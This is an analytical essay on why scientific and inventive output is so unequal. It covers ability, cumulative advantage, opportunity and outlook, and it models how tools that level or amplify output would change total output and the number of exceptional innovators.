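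Selection can't explain the inequality in scientific output, however. In *Which Scientific Elite?*, Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2009) studied all 13,479 university professors and researchers in Quebec, including the nearly one third who had published nothing in the journals covered over eight years. In the whole group, 20 percent of the researchers accounted for 80 percent of the papers. Leaving out those without papers made output look more equal, with 42 percent of the remaining researchers accounting for 80 percent of the papers.

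Chambers (2016) found that managers' ratings fitted a normal curve best, while objective measures fitted an exponential curve, which is skewed but has a thinner tail than a Pareto curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis had left out supervisors' ratings, arguing that companies often tell raters to follow a bell curve and train them not to give too many high or low marks. The bell curve in ratings may therefore result from those instructions, and the skew in nominations may similarly result from the threshold.

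In the argument from rarity, the reply by Beck and colleagues weakens claims about talent more than claims about output. Innovation consists of successes, so it makes sense to count them. If 5 percent of researchers produce a quarter of the articles in leading journals, then output is concentrated, however skill is distributed. But we can't infer from this that ability is equally skewed. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) makes a similar point about citations, which could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability were not, for instance if everyone cited whichever paper already had the most citations.

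### Curves with a cutoff

Aguinis, Ji and Joo (2018) ran a fairer test than Aguinis's earlier one in *Gender Productivity Gap Among Star Performers in STEM and Other Scientific Fields*. Instead of comparing only two curves, they compared several, including the normal, the lognormal and the pure power law, and eliminated those that fitted worse. They used articles from 2006 to 2015 in leading journals of mathematics, genetics, applied psychology and mathematical psychology. The largest sample, in genetics, had 45,007 researchers. A power law with an exponential cutoff fitted best in all four fields, for both women and men.

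Such a curve behaves like a power law at first, but an extra factor makes very high values increasingly rare. Smolinsky found that it also fits Lotka's chemists better than the pure power law does. In Smolinsky's version, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to n^(−1.815) × e^(−0.0173n). The exponential factor lowers the count by only 16 percent at ten papers, but it halves the count at 40 and removes more than 80 percent at 100. At 346 papers, it leaves about one author for every 400 that the power law alone would predict.

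Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that Lotka cut off the most productive end of his data before fitting the curve. His inverse square law therefore describes ordinary chemists better than exceptional ones.

Smolinsky's statistical test decisively favours the cutoff, with a score of 117.8 against a significance threshold of 6.64. But Smolinsky warns that with thousands of authors, even small differences between curves produce large scores. On another measure of fit Smolinsky used, each curve was furthest from the data among authors with only one paper, not among the most prolific. *The Science of Science* also cautions that telling a power law from a lognormal curve often takes a lot of data.

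Aguinis and colleagues also treat the shape of each curve as evidence of the process that produced it. They argue that a power law with a cutoff arises when people add to their output at different rates, so that the gaps grow steadily. A pure power law would suggest rare, unpredictable leaps, as when one breakthrough leads to several more. The shape alone seems insufficient to identify the process, since quite different processes can produce similar shapes. For example, Price showed in 1976 that the inverse-square law is a limiting case of a model in which success breeds success, and that model does not require eight hurdles.

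If the distribution of output has a cutoff, stars are still far above the average, but a larger population is unlikely to keep producing people who are ten or a hundred times more productive than the previous record holder. Total output then depends more on the number of productive people than it would under a pure power law, where one more extreme person could noticeably change the total.

### Who belongs to the elite

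Each curve so far ranks people on a single measure, but who comes top depends partly on which measure is used. Larivière and colleagues ranked Quebec researchers by papers, citations, number of funded projects and total funding. They found that 20.4 percent of researchers were in the top 10 percent on at least one measure, but only 3.2 percent were on all four.

If the four indicators agreed perfectly, both figures would be 10 percent. If they were independent, 34 percent of researchers would make at least one list (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34), and about one in 10,000 would make all four. The rankings therefore agree to some extent, and some agreement is expected because two of the indicators concern funding. But half of the best-funded researchers were among neither the most productive nor the most cited.

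How much a small elite appears to dominate science also depends on the indicator. Among the Quebec researchers, the top 27 percent accounted for 80 percent of funded projects. For papers, the top 20 percent accounted for the same share, compared with 14 percent for funding and only 10 percent for citations. In the humanities, where many scholars write books that the database did not cover, only 1.4 percent of researchers were in the top 10 percent on all four indicators.

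Papers and citations overlapped more than the other pairs, with 6.9 percent of researchers in the top 10 percent on both. That seems to conflict with a much larger study, *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity* (Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, 2014), which analysed 7.7 million articles from 2003 to 2011 in 30 fields. It found almost no correlation (0.02) between how many articles a person wrote and how often others cited each one.

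The two results are compatible because Larivière and colleagues counted total citations, while Ruiz-Castillo and Costas used citations per article. Prolific authors have more chances to be cited, so they rank high on the total even if their individual papers are no better than anyone else's. The number of papers someone publishes is almost no help in predicting how influential their typical article is.

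Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found a similar skew in every field. On average, about 69 percent of authors published a single article in nine years, and the most productive 5.9 percent accounted for 35 percent of the articles. Their method sometimes split one person's work among several identities, which would exaggerate the number of authors with only one article. They also gave every co-author full credit for an article, and some articles had more than 3,000 authors. The most prolific person in physics and materials science had 1,547 articles, or more than three a week.

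A person can reach such totals without being the source of the ideas. According to *The Science of Science*, laboratory technicians in some fields are named on hundreds of papers, occasionally as many as a thousand, although colleagues rarely regard them as the intellectual owners of the research. An inventor whose only patent founds an industry would rank far below them in any count of output.

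## Why exceptional innovators are rare

The second premise of the argument from rarity is that a tool does not supply what sets exceptional innovators apart. Whether that is true depends on why these people are rare. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, more than one of which can be true: ability, luck that builds on itself, opportunity in childhood, and an outlook that people pick up from one another.

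### Ability

Researchers usually notice able people only after they have succeeded, which makes it hard to tell whether ability caused the success. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) avoided this problem by starting with teenagers. Each year, countries send up to six school pupils to the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaulé looked up how many mathematics papers the 4,710 people who competed from 1981 to 2000 had published by 2015, and how often others had cited those papers.

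Even in this tiny elite, higher scorers achieved more. Each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more publications, 4.5 percent more citations, and a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics. Part of the gain in publications and citations therefore came from high scorers being more likely to become mathematicians. But among the 1,023 contestants who earned a doctorate, each point was still associated with about 2 percent more publications and 4 percent more citations.

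A high score could also lead to success without reflecting ability, for example if universities were impressed by the medal. Agarwal and Gaulé tested this at the medal thresholds. In 2000, a gold medal required 30 points, so contestants with 29 and 30 points had done almost equally well but received different medals. If the medal itself helped, careers should improve sharply at each threshold, but they did not. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. However, higher scorers also did better among gold medallists, who all had the same medal.

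The gap was widest for the best work. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2018, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, 14 went to people who had won Olympiad medals. Agarwal and Gaulé calculate that an Olympiad gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. The exact multiple is unreliable because only about 0.2 percent of the contestants, roughly nine people, have won a Fields Medal. Still, Olympiad medallists were much further ahead of other mathematicians in top honours than in publications, which suggests that ability matters more for exceptional research than for routine work.

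If the gain per Olympiad point held over the whole range, a contestant with a perfect score would publish about three times as many papers as one with no points and receive more than six times as many citations. These differences are large, but much smaller than those among Lotka's chemists, the most prolific of whom wrote 346 papers. Olympiad scores explain only about 8 percent of the variation in publications and citations. That figure probably understates the role of ability in the general population, since everyone at an Olympiad is good at mathematics and a few hours of problems measure ability only roughly. But only 22 percent of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. Most of the best young problem-solvers in the world did not become research mathematicians, so something besides ability must have been scarce.

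Agarwal and Gaulé also point out that a teenager's score may reflect innate ability, practice or both. If the score mostly reflects innate ability, teaching will produce few additional mathematicians of this quality, and a tool would have to do some of the hard reasoning itself. If practice matters a lot, a tool that supplied good problems and patient coaching could make such people more common.

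### Luck and accumulated advantage

Scientists who succeed early, for whatever reason, tend to get more money, better colleagues and a larger audience for their next paper. The sociologist Robert Merton called this cumulative advantage. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he named one part of it the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which whoever has plenty receives more.

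Merton's evidence came largely from interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman conducted with Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. Many of them said they received too much credit for joint work. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton argues that this testimony is credible because the laureates were the ones who benefited from the extra credit. The essay also describes two papers by the geneticists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby, which a journal printed back to back. Hubby's name came first on the paper that set out their method, and Lewontin's came first on the paper that applied it. Other scientists cited Hubby's paper about 310 times and Lewontin's about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby thought this was because Lewontin was already well known in the field.

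The two papers had different contents, so this isn't a clean comparison. A story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh comes closer to an experiment. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, someone accidentally left Rayleigh's name off a manuscript, and a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected it as the work of a crank. The committee accepted it after learning who had written it.

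Colleagues have often ignored women scientists or denied them credit. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, collected so many cases that she proposed a separate term, the Matilda effect, after the suffragist Matilda J. Gage. Merton's original paper on the Matthew effect is arguably an example, since he admitted in 1973 that it had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a co-author.

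Misplaced credit can make innovators look rarer than they are. Zuckerman and Hubby, for example, did their work even if historians overlook them. Misplaced resources can reduce the actual number of innovators, because a scientist who never gets a laboratory doesn't do the work at all. Merton's cases mostly concern credit, and a collection of cases can't show how much of the inequality in science comes from misplaced credit or misplaced resources.

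Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to measure luck directly. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. They found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

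Physicists publish their most cited work more often in the first 20 years of their careers than later because they publish more papers in those years, and each paper is another chance to produce that work. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers but kept the publication dates, the pattern stayed the same.

If luck were everything, though, physicists with the same number of papers would have similar records, and they did not. Some people's papers did consistently better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

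c = Q × p,

where c is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had personal factors of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. With the same luck, the first would get nearly seven times as many citations as the third.

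The personal factor appears stable over a career. Among 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, 95 percent had values for the first and second halves of their careers that differed by no more than chance would produce. The factor also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations, the h-index or the number of papers did.

In this model, luck matters much less over a whole career than for a single paper. In logarithms, ln c = ln Q + ln p, and since the personal factor Q and luck p are independent, the variances of the two terms add. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for ln Q and 0.93 for ln p, so luck accounts for 82 percent of the variation between individual papers (0.93 ÷ 1.14). But luck averages out over many papers. If scientists have 28 papers each, which is typical in this sample, luck adds a variance of only 0.93 ÷ 28, or 0.033, to their averages. The personal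 factor then accounts for 86 percent of the differences between those averages (0.21 ÷ 0.243).

So one famous paper is weak evidence that its author is exceptional, but a career of well-cited papers strongly suggests that something about the author or their circumstances is unusual. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applied the same model to other creative fields and found that one-hit wonders in music and film typically had low personal factors and one very lucky draw.

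No one knows what the personal factor consists of. Albert-László Barabási, who led the research, described it as a combination of ability, education and knowledge. *Success can come at any age, according to study* (Singer, 2016) quotes Roberta Sinatra, who was more cautious, as saying that the factor "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and may reflect where someone works or studied, or their gender.

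An exceptional record might be a product of early luck. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Citations went to papers at random at first. After that, scientists mostly copied existing citations, favoring papers by scientists who already had many. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist ended up with three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations had stayed random, the chance of this would have been about 0.2 percent.

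Simkin's model shows that a few people can dominate the most cited papers without being more talented. It doesn't explain why the personal factor stays level over a career, because the simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start. If scientists dominated mainly because of growing fame, their later papers should be cited more than their early ones, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend. Simkin also found that 27 percent of winners of the Abel Prize, another leading award in mathematics, were among the most cited 0.93 percent of mathematicians. Citations therefore seem to reflect something that expert judges value, although fame may influence judges too.

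A bigger gap in the evidence on luck is that almost everyone who left physics early is missing. The 2,887 physicists, drawn from a database of nearly 237,000, all had long careers, so the study can't detect whether bad luck with a first project ends many careers.

If exceptional work were mainly a matter of chance, a tool that made attempts easier would help. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, which gives each scientist a personal factor, such a tool would help some people far more than others. They calculate that if a scientist with a factor of 1.2 writes 100 papers, the best will get about 30 citations on average, and that writing twice as many papers would add only seven citations to that figure. With a factor of 10, the best paper would get about 250, and doubling the number of papers would add more than 50. If the personal factor comes from accumulated advantage, a more useful tool would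 give unknown scientists some of what fame brings, such as assistants, equipment and careful readers.

### Opportunity

Children of rich parents are far more likely to become inventors. Bell and colleagues studied Americans born from 1980 to 1984 and found that 8 in every 1,000 children from the richest 1 percent of families had become inventors, ten times the rate among children from families with below-median incomes.

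Part of this gap could reflect ability. To find out how much, Bell and colleagues used the mathematics scores of New York City public school pupils in third grade, when children are eight or nine. Of every 1,000 pupils from the richest fifth of families in the sample, 1.93 became inventors, compared with 0.52 of every 1,000 others. Reweighting the poorer pupils to give them the same distribution of scores as the richer pupils raised their rate to 0.96, so differences in scores explained 31 percent of the gap. Among pupils in the top 5 percent for mathematics, those from richer families were still more than twice as likely to become inventors.

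By eighth grade, test scores explained 48 percent of the gap. Bell and colleagues favour the explanation that poorer children start out nearly level and fall behind as they grow up, but they acknowledge that tests at older ages may instead measure inborn ability better. Test scores also can't rule out inherited differences in what people want to do.

They therefore looked for direct effects of childhood surroundings. Children of inventors were nine times as likely as other children to become inventors, which could be due to either genes or upbringing. But the US patent system divides technologies into 445 narrow classes, and children were at least five times as likely to patent in their father's class as in the most closely related one. Someone is unlikely to inherit a talent for modulators but not for oscillators, so the children had presumably learned something at home. They also tended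 to patent in the same classes as their fathers' colleagues and their neighbours.

Growing up around inventors appears to affect whether people invent, not just what they invent. Bell and colleagues studied children whose families moved once between regions, and compared those who made similar moves at different ages. They did this because families who choose to move to a region full of inventors may differ from families who don't. The earlier children moved to a region with many inventors, the more likely they were to become inventors. The results imply that about 75 percent of the relationship between a region's patent rate and its children's later patenting is due to the place itself.

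Growing up in a region like Austin instead of one like New Orleans raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by an estimated 37 percent. Because inventors are so rare, that is only about one more inventor for every 2,200 children, counting patents up to early adulthood. The estimate depends on the assumption that families who move when their children are young don't differ in other relevant ways from families who move later. Comparing siblings, a stricter test, gave similar estimates, but there were too few inventors for the results to be statistically significant.

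Girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up near female inventors, while the number of male inventors nearby made no clear difference. Bell and colleagues estimate that if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones, the gender gap in inventing would shrink by about half.

Money is probably not the main obstacle either. People from families earning about $420,000 a year invent at a rate 22 percent higher than people from families earning about $193,000, though few families at either level would struggle to pay for an education. In Finland, education is free from kindergarten to doctorate. Yet according to Jaravel (2025), in *Innovation's Unseen Frontier*, a study of Finnish inventors by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that invention rates differed by family background about as much as in the United States.

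The Finnish study also included IQ scores from an army entrance exam. According to Agarwal and Gaulé's summary, people with higher visuospatial IQ, meaning skill with shapes and patterns, were more likely to become inventors, but the correlation was relatively weak. This doesn't show that ability is unimportant, because correlations with rare outcomes are usually low. If 1 percent of people became inventors, and all of them came from the top tenth of scorers, the correlation between being in the top tenth and becoming an inventor would be only 0.3.

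A person's country of origin matters even after their ability has been identified. Among mathematics Olympiad contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries published 35 percent fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries and received 57 percent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, about the same gap as between contestants whose scores differed by 15 points.

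Agarwal and Gaulé found no sign that the gap arises because poorer countries drill their teams harder, so that the same score reflects less talent. Contestants from poorer countries were less likely to have competed more than once, which suggests that they had less training. The main difference was that they were less likely to become mathematicians. Those who earned doctorates were not clearly less productive than their counterparts from richer countries, but contestants from poorer countries were much less likely to earn a doctorate at home and no more likely to earn one abroad. Weak mathematics departments in their home countries seem to be part of the reason, though some contestants may have preferred better-paid work.

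If opportunity is scarce, the right tool depends on which opportunity is missing. Free lessons might help a teenager whose country has few mathematicians, but Finland's experience suggests that free education leaves much of the gap between rich and poor families in place. Contact with people who already do the work may be harder to replace, although it needn't take long. Jaravel cites a 2023 study by Thomas Breda and others in which brief meetings with women scientists changed what high-school girls chose to study, especially among girls with the best marks.

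### Outlook

The historian Anton Howes argues in *Is innovation in human nature?* that most people don't innovate because it never occurs to them. He thinks people must first get the idea that they could improve the things around them, usually from someone who already has it. Many explanations of the Industrial Revolution that point to patents, secure property or growing demand assume instead that people had always been ready to innovate and were waiting until it was profitable.

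John Kay's flying shuttle is Howes's favourite example because so many of the usual explanations for invention fail for it. The shuttle required no new science or materials. Demand wasn't new either, because wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Kay had little training. According to *Origins of Innovation*, an essay on the history of animal breeding, he claimed to have been an apprentice for only a month before making his first textile invention. He couldn't count on a reward, because the law forbade machines that saved labour in this way. Howes thinks earlier weavers had simply never thought of looking for a better method.

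Howes gives a modern example from a conference where several hundred people wore name tags that kept flipping over and hiding their names. Only one person wrote their name on the back as well, though it would have taken everyone else a few seconds.

The name tags are weaker evidence than they seem, because they only show how many people made one small improvement, with a small benefit, on one occasion. Some of the people who didn't make it may have improved plenty of things at home or at work. In Britain, about 6 percent of adults make or modify a product for their own use within a three-year period, which suggests that the idea of improving things does occur to people.

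Howes's argument about the shuttle also relies on the lack of any record of an earlier one. An earlier weaver might have thought of something similar but kept quiet, fearing the kind of anger that later drove Kay abroad, and so left no record. Historians can't easily distinguish people who never had an idea from people who had one and gave it up.

An invention can also seem obvious in hindsight, as if nobody had thought to try it, even if people at the time were looking for improvements and couldn't find them. Farmers kept animals for thousands of years before breeders such as Robert Bakewell began selecting them systematically in the 18th century. *Origins of Innovation* describes how small herds, poor records and little control over which animals mated made it hard to see that selection worked. The biologist Matthew Cobb concludes that people lacked the unusually large sets of data needed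 to see it.

Incentives may also have mattered more than Howes allows. Howes quotes the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who blamed the lack of innovation on "dronish, sleepy, and stupid indifference". But *Origins of Innovation* quotes a passage in which Young explains differences between English sheep breeds by their prices. Leicestershire breeders could charge very high prices for the use of their rams, and they improved their sheep enormously. In counties where a ram sold for 20 guineas at most, breeders had improved their sheep little or not at all.

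An improving outlook doesn't seem to be enough by itself, either. The Greeks and Romans had no industrial revolution, though *Origins of Innovation* suggests that they may have had this outlook, because their philosophers believed that knowledge had advanced and they built on each other's work.

Howes's claim is more convincing as one explanation among several. Inventors often knew other inventors before they invented anything, but this could be because people with similar interests seek each other out. Bell and colleagues largely avoid that problem by studying children, who don't choose where they grow up. They found that contact with inventors makes children more likely to invent, but not whether those children acquired an outlook, a technical skill or useful connections.

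Someone who has never thought of improving a loom won't ask a machine how to do it. If people innovate rarely because they aren't in the habit of looking for improvements, a tool that only follows instructions will do little, however capable it is. One that shows people what others like them have changed might do more. Prestige can also spread that habit at little expense. The Society of Arts, founded in London in 1754 to encourage useful improvements, gave a duke a gold medal for planting trees, and other landowners began competing with one another. The society later claimed credit for the planting of 60 million trees.

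### Lost Einsteins

A shortage of opportunity matters most for innovation if it stops people who would have done exceptional work. Bell and colleagues concluded that barriers to becoming an inventor in the United States keep out strong and weak candidates alike, and that the country has many "lost Einsteins", people who would have made important inventions if they had met inventors as children. If the barriers mostly stopped weaker candidates, inventors from the groups that face the highest barriers should be better than average, because only the strongest would have made it. But women, members of minorities and people from lower-income families who became inventors were no more likely than other inventors to have highly cited patents.

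The Matilda effect, the tendency to give women too little credit for their work, could weaken this conclusion. If it lowers citations to women's patents, women with average citation counts may have done above-average work. The barriers would then be keeping out more of the weaker candidates than the citations suggest.

Bell and colleagues also estimated that the United States would have 4.04 times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. They lacked national data on race, so they used the rate for all men from those families, 86 percent of whom are white.

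They give two cautions about this number. People who didn't become inventors are doing other work, some of which may be just as valuable, so society would not necessarily be better off if they had become inventors. The calculation also ignores how inventors would affect one another, and each might achieve less if there were four times as many. Agarwal and Gaulé cite research showing a similar effect in mathematics, where Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed displaced some American ones.

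Other estimates cover different populations and measure different things.

| Source | What would have to change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | All Americans invent at the rate of men from the richest fifth of families | 304% more inventors |
| Agarwal and Gaulé | Olympiad contestants from poorer countries produce as much as those from rich countries with the same scores | 10% more papers and 17% more citations from contestants |
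| A 2023 study reported by Jaravel | Talented young people everywhere have equal opportunities | 42% more scientific output worldwide |
| A 2023 model reported by Jaravel | Women have the same access as men to careers in innovation | 70% faster productivity growth |
| Jaravel | Everyone in the top 1% of skill has equal opportunities | 55% faster economic growth |

The Olympiad figure is low partly because it counts only people whose talent had already been discovered, so it misses teenagers who never hear of the Olympiad. Each country can send only six contestants, however large its population, and about half of the contestants in the sample came from high-income countries, where only a small minority of the world's people live.

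The growth figures call for more caution than the others because they are model predictions, not results observed in any country. A 70 percent increase would raise annual productivity growth from 2 percent to 3.4 percent. Many of the most skilled people without equal opportunities are women, so the two growth estimates overlap and can't be added together.

The fourfold estimate for the United States is probably too high as a count of latent innovators, because it assumes that all groups have the same ability and interest in inventing. A rough correction is to remove the share of the gap that test scores explain. Third-grade scores explain 31 percent of the gap by family income. If they explained the same share of the whole shortfall, equal opportunity would multiply the number of inventors by about 3.1 instead of 4. Eighth-grade scores explain 48 percent, which would lower the multiple to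 about 2.6.

This correction may be too large, because a poor environment can lower test scores and third-grade scores explain only 2.4 percent of the gender gap. It may also be too small, if groups differ in interests for reasons unrelated to opportunity. A reasonable guess is that for every American who becomes an inventor, one to three others could have.

Even if the number of inventors quadrupled, only about 4 percent of Americans would patent at some point in their lives, up from about 1 percent. Among people born from 1980 to 1984, highly cited inventors would go from one in 9,400 to about one in 2,300, provided that the new inventors were as good as the existing ones and the standard for "highly cited" stayed the same. Bell and colleagues also see little scope for increasing the number of inventors among low-income children who score below the top 10 percent in third-grade mathematics.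 Opportunity seems to increase the effect of ability and to do little without it.

The second premise is therefore partly wrong. Some of what sets exceptional innovators apart is ability that a tutor or mentor probably can't supply, but a large part is contact, training and encouragement. Many able people never get these, so the current number of innovators is a poor guide to how many there could be.

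The missing innovators might also invent different things from the existing ones. Jaravel notes that people often work on problems they know from their own lives. Josephine Cochrane invented a dishwasher in the 19th century to protect her fine china, and Christopher Gray, the son of a struggling single mother, created an app that helps students find scholarships. Innovators from high-income families tend to develop products for high-income customers and are less likely to work on basic needs such as food.

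## What a tool does to an unequal distribution

A tool's effect on innovation depends on who benefits from it and on how much those people already produce. Sceptics and optimists mostly argue about who benefits. But if a few people do most of the important work, helping them might matter more than helping everybody else, and simple arithmetic shows when it would.

### Five effects on one population

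Suppose a country has a million makers, whose yearly output follows a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5. The least productive make 1 unit of valuable new work, the median maker makes 1.6 and the average is 3, so the total is 3 million. Call anyone who makes at least 100 units an exceptional innovator. There are 1,000 of them, and they produce 10 percent of the total.

Setting a = 1.5 is a reasonable assumption. It implies that the top 1 percent produce 21.5 percent of all output, and Bell and colleagues found that the best-paid 1 percent of US inventors earn a little over 22 percent of all inventors' income. O'Boyle and Aguinis found that counts of papers are less concentrated.

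A tool could add a fixed amount to everyone's output, multiply everyone's output, raise only the weakest makers' output, multiply only the strongest makers' output, or bring in new makers. The table shows all five cases, with two versions each of the last two.

| What the tool does | Total output | Who produces more | Exceptional innovators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 million | Nobody | 1,000 |
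| Adds 3 units to everyone's output | 6.00 million | Everyone | 1,047 |
| Doubles everyone's output | 6.00 million | Everyone | 2,828 |
| Lifts everyone below the median to the median | 3.17 million | 50% | 1,000 |
| Doubles the output of the top 1% | 3.65 million | 1% | 2,828 |
| Doubles the output of everyone except the top 1% | 5.35 million | 99% | 1,000 |
| Brings in a million newcomers with the same spread of output | 6.00 million | Newcomers | 2,000 |
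| Brings in a million newcomers who make half a unit each | 3.50 million | Newcomers | 1,000 |

Doubling the output of the top 1 percent raises the total by 21.5 percent, while doubling everyone else's raises it by 78.5 percent. So even in this very unequal population, most of the gain from a tool that helps everyone by the same proportion comes from the other 99 percent. A 10 percent improvement among the 99 percent adds as much as a 36 percent improvement among the top 1 percent. The improvement needed from the top 1 percent depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. To match the same 10 percent improvement, they would have to improve by 90 percent with a = 2, but by only 9 percent under Pareto's 80:20 rule.

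The effect on the number of exceptional innovators is different. Doubling the output of only the top 1 percent creates exactly as many new ones as doubling everyone's output. The 1,828 people who cross the 100-unit bar all made between 50 and 100 units before, and anyone who makes more than 21.5 units is already in the top 1 percent. Doubling everyone else's output creates none, because it would take them to about 43 units at most.

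This is a problem for the argument from rarity, whose third premise is that a tool raises the output only of people who already have what exceptional innovation requires. If that is true and the tool doubles their output, the number of exceptional innovators nearly triples. The gains are narrow only in that 99 percent of makers produce no more than before, and they may still benefit from what the others make.

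Adding 3 units to everyone's output doubles the total, just as doubling each person's output does, but it creates only 47 more exceptional innovators. Three extra units quadruple the output of someone who makes 1 but add only about 3% to the output of someone who makes 90. A tool could therefore transform most people's work and double the country's output without much effect on the number of exceptional innovators.

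### Levelling and amplifying tools

Whether a tool helps less productive people more than it helps more productive people depends on whether we measure the gain in units of output or as a percentage. Let φ(x) be what a person makes with the tool if they would make x without it. Then φ(x)/x is the factor by which the tool multiplies their output. A tool is levelling if this factor falls as x rises, amplifying if it increases with x, and neutral if it is the same for everyone.

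These definitions match a theorem about inequality that the economists Fellman and Jakobsson proved independently in 1976. Economists often describe inequality with a Lorenz curve, one version of which shows the share of the total produced by the top 1 percent, the top 2 percent, and so on down to everyone. If φ(x)/x rises with x, every top group's share grows or stays the same. If it falls, every top group's share shrinks or stays the same, and if it is constant, the shares don't change. *The theorem of Fellman and Jakobsson* (Egghe, 2009) gives a short proof and discusses uses in the study of publications.

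Economists know the result best from taxation. In *Inequality reducing properties of income tax schedules*, Carbonell-Nicolau and Llavador (2018) summarise it as showing that an income tax reduces inequality if and only if the average tax rate rises with income. Such a tax leaves richer people with a smaller fraction of their income, so φ(x)/x falls as x rises.

Adding the same 3 units to everyone's output is levelling by this definition, and it cuts the top 1 percent's share from 21.5 to 11.3 percent. Doubling the output of the top 1 percent is amplifying and raises their share to 35.5 percent. Doubling everyone's output is neutral. Someone who measures gaps in units would say that it favours the strong, because the gap between a person who makes 1 unit and a person who makes 100 grows from 99 units to 198.

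The theorem also requires that the tool not change who outranks whom. A tool that doubled the output of everyone except the top 1 percent would violate this condition, because a person who made 21 units would now make 42 and overtake many people who used to be ahead.

The same tool can also change character as it improves. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model a worker who improves a product step by step. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and if they spot one, carrying it out brings a net benefit M. The process ends when they fail to spot anything. The expected value of the whole process is

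V = γM / (1 − γ).

The chance γ reflects judgment, while M depends on skill at carrying out the work, which the tool partly replaces. Suppose an expert has γ = 0.8 and M = 3, so V is 12, and a novice has γ = 0.5 and M = 1, so V is 1. A tool that does the work equally well for both, with M = 4, raises V to 16 for the expert and 4 for the novice. The expert is now four times as productive as the novice, down from twelve times. If a better version then raises M to 8 for both, V rises to 32 and 8. The expert is still four times as productive, but the gap in V has doubled from 12 to 24.

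Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a tool may first reduce inequality by replacing the skills of the best workers, and later increase it by making good judgment more valuable. In the example above, the later stage widens the gap in units but is neutral in percentages. It would be amplifying in the stricter sense only if better judges also gained more from each improvement or used the tool to spot more improvements. An early finding that a tool helps novices most is therefore a poor guide to the effects of later tools.

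New producers need separate treatment because φ(x) describes only people who were already producing. Egghe shows that the theorem doesn't extend to cases where the number of producers changes. If the highest and lowest outputs stay the same but the average changes, the old and new Lorenz curves always cross, so neither population is more unequal at every level.

If two people make 10 units each and two make 1 unit each, the top quarter makes 45 percent of the output and the bottom quarter makes 4.5 percent. When four newcomers who make 1 unit each join them, the top quarter's share rises to 77 percent and the bottom quarter's to 7.7 percent, both at the expense of the middle. A sceptic could point to the top quarter's gain and an optimist to the bottom quarter's, but both gains arose only because four more people started making things.

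### High bars magnify small shifts

Many of the traits behind output probably aren't heavy-tailed, even if output itself is. Suppose an ability follows a normal distribution and a tool raises everyone's ability by 0.2 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gain of 3 points, which few people would notice in themselves. The shift's effect on the number of people above a threshold depends on how high the threshold is.

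| Bar, in standard deviations above the old average | People above it, per million, before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 35,930 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,555 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 72 | 2.3 |

In a normal distribution, the higher the bar, the more people there are just below it for each person above it, so a small improvement for everyone can more than double the number of extremely able people. The gain at the highest bar is still only about 41 people per million, compared with more than 13,000 at the lowest.

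A fixed addition has the opposite effect on Pareto-distributed output. Among the million makers, adding 3 units to everyone's output multiplies the number above 10 units by 1.7, the number above 100 by 1.05 and the number above 1,000 by only 1.005. A tool has to multiply output to shift the extreme tail. If it multiplies everyone's output by k, the number of people above any high bar rises by the same factor, kᵃ. Doubling everyone's output therefore multiplies that number by 2^1.5, or 2.8.

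Shockley's hurdle model links the two cases because it treats output as the product of several skills, which makes the logarithm of output roughly normal. If a tool raises everyone's chance of clearing one of the eight hurdles by 22 percent, everyone's output rises by 22 percent. If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of σ = 1, it rises by 0.2 standard deviations (ln 1.22 ≈ 0.2). The number of people who produce at least 55 times the original median, which is four standard deviations above it, then rises by a factor of 2.3. If output followed a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, the same 22 percent increase would raise the number of people above any high threshold by a factor of only 1.35.

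Researchers often can't tell these two curves apart in publication data. So people who agreed that a tool raised all output by 22 percent could still reasonably disagree about whether the number of extreme performers would rise by a third or would more than double.

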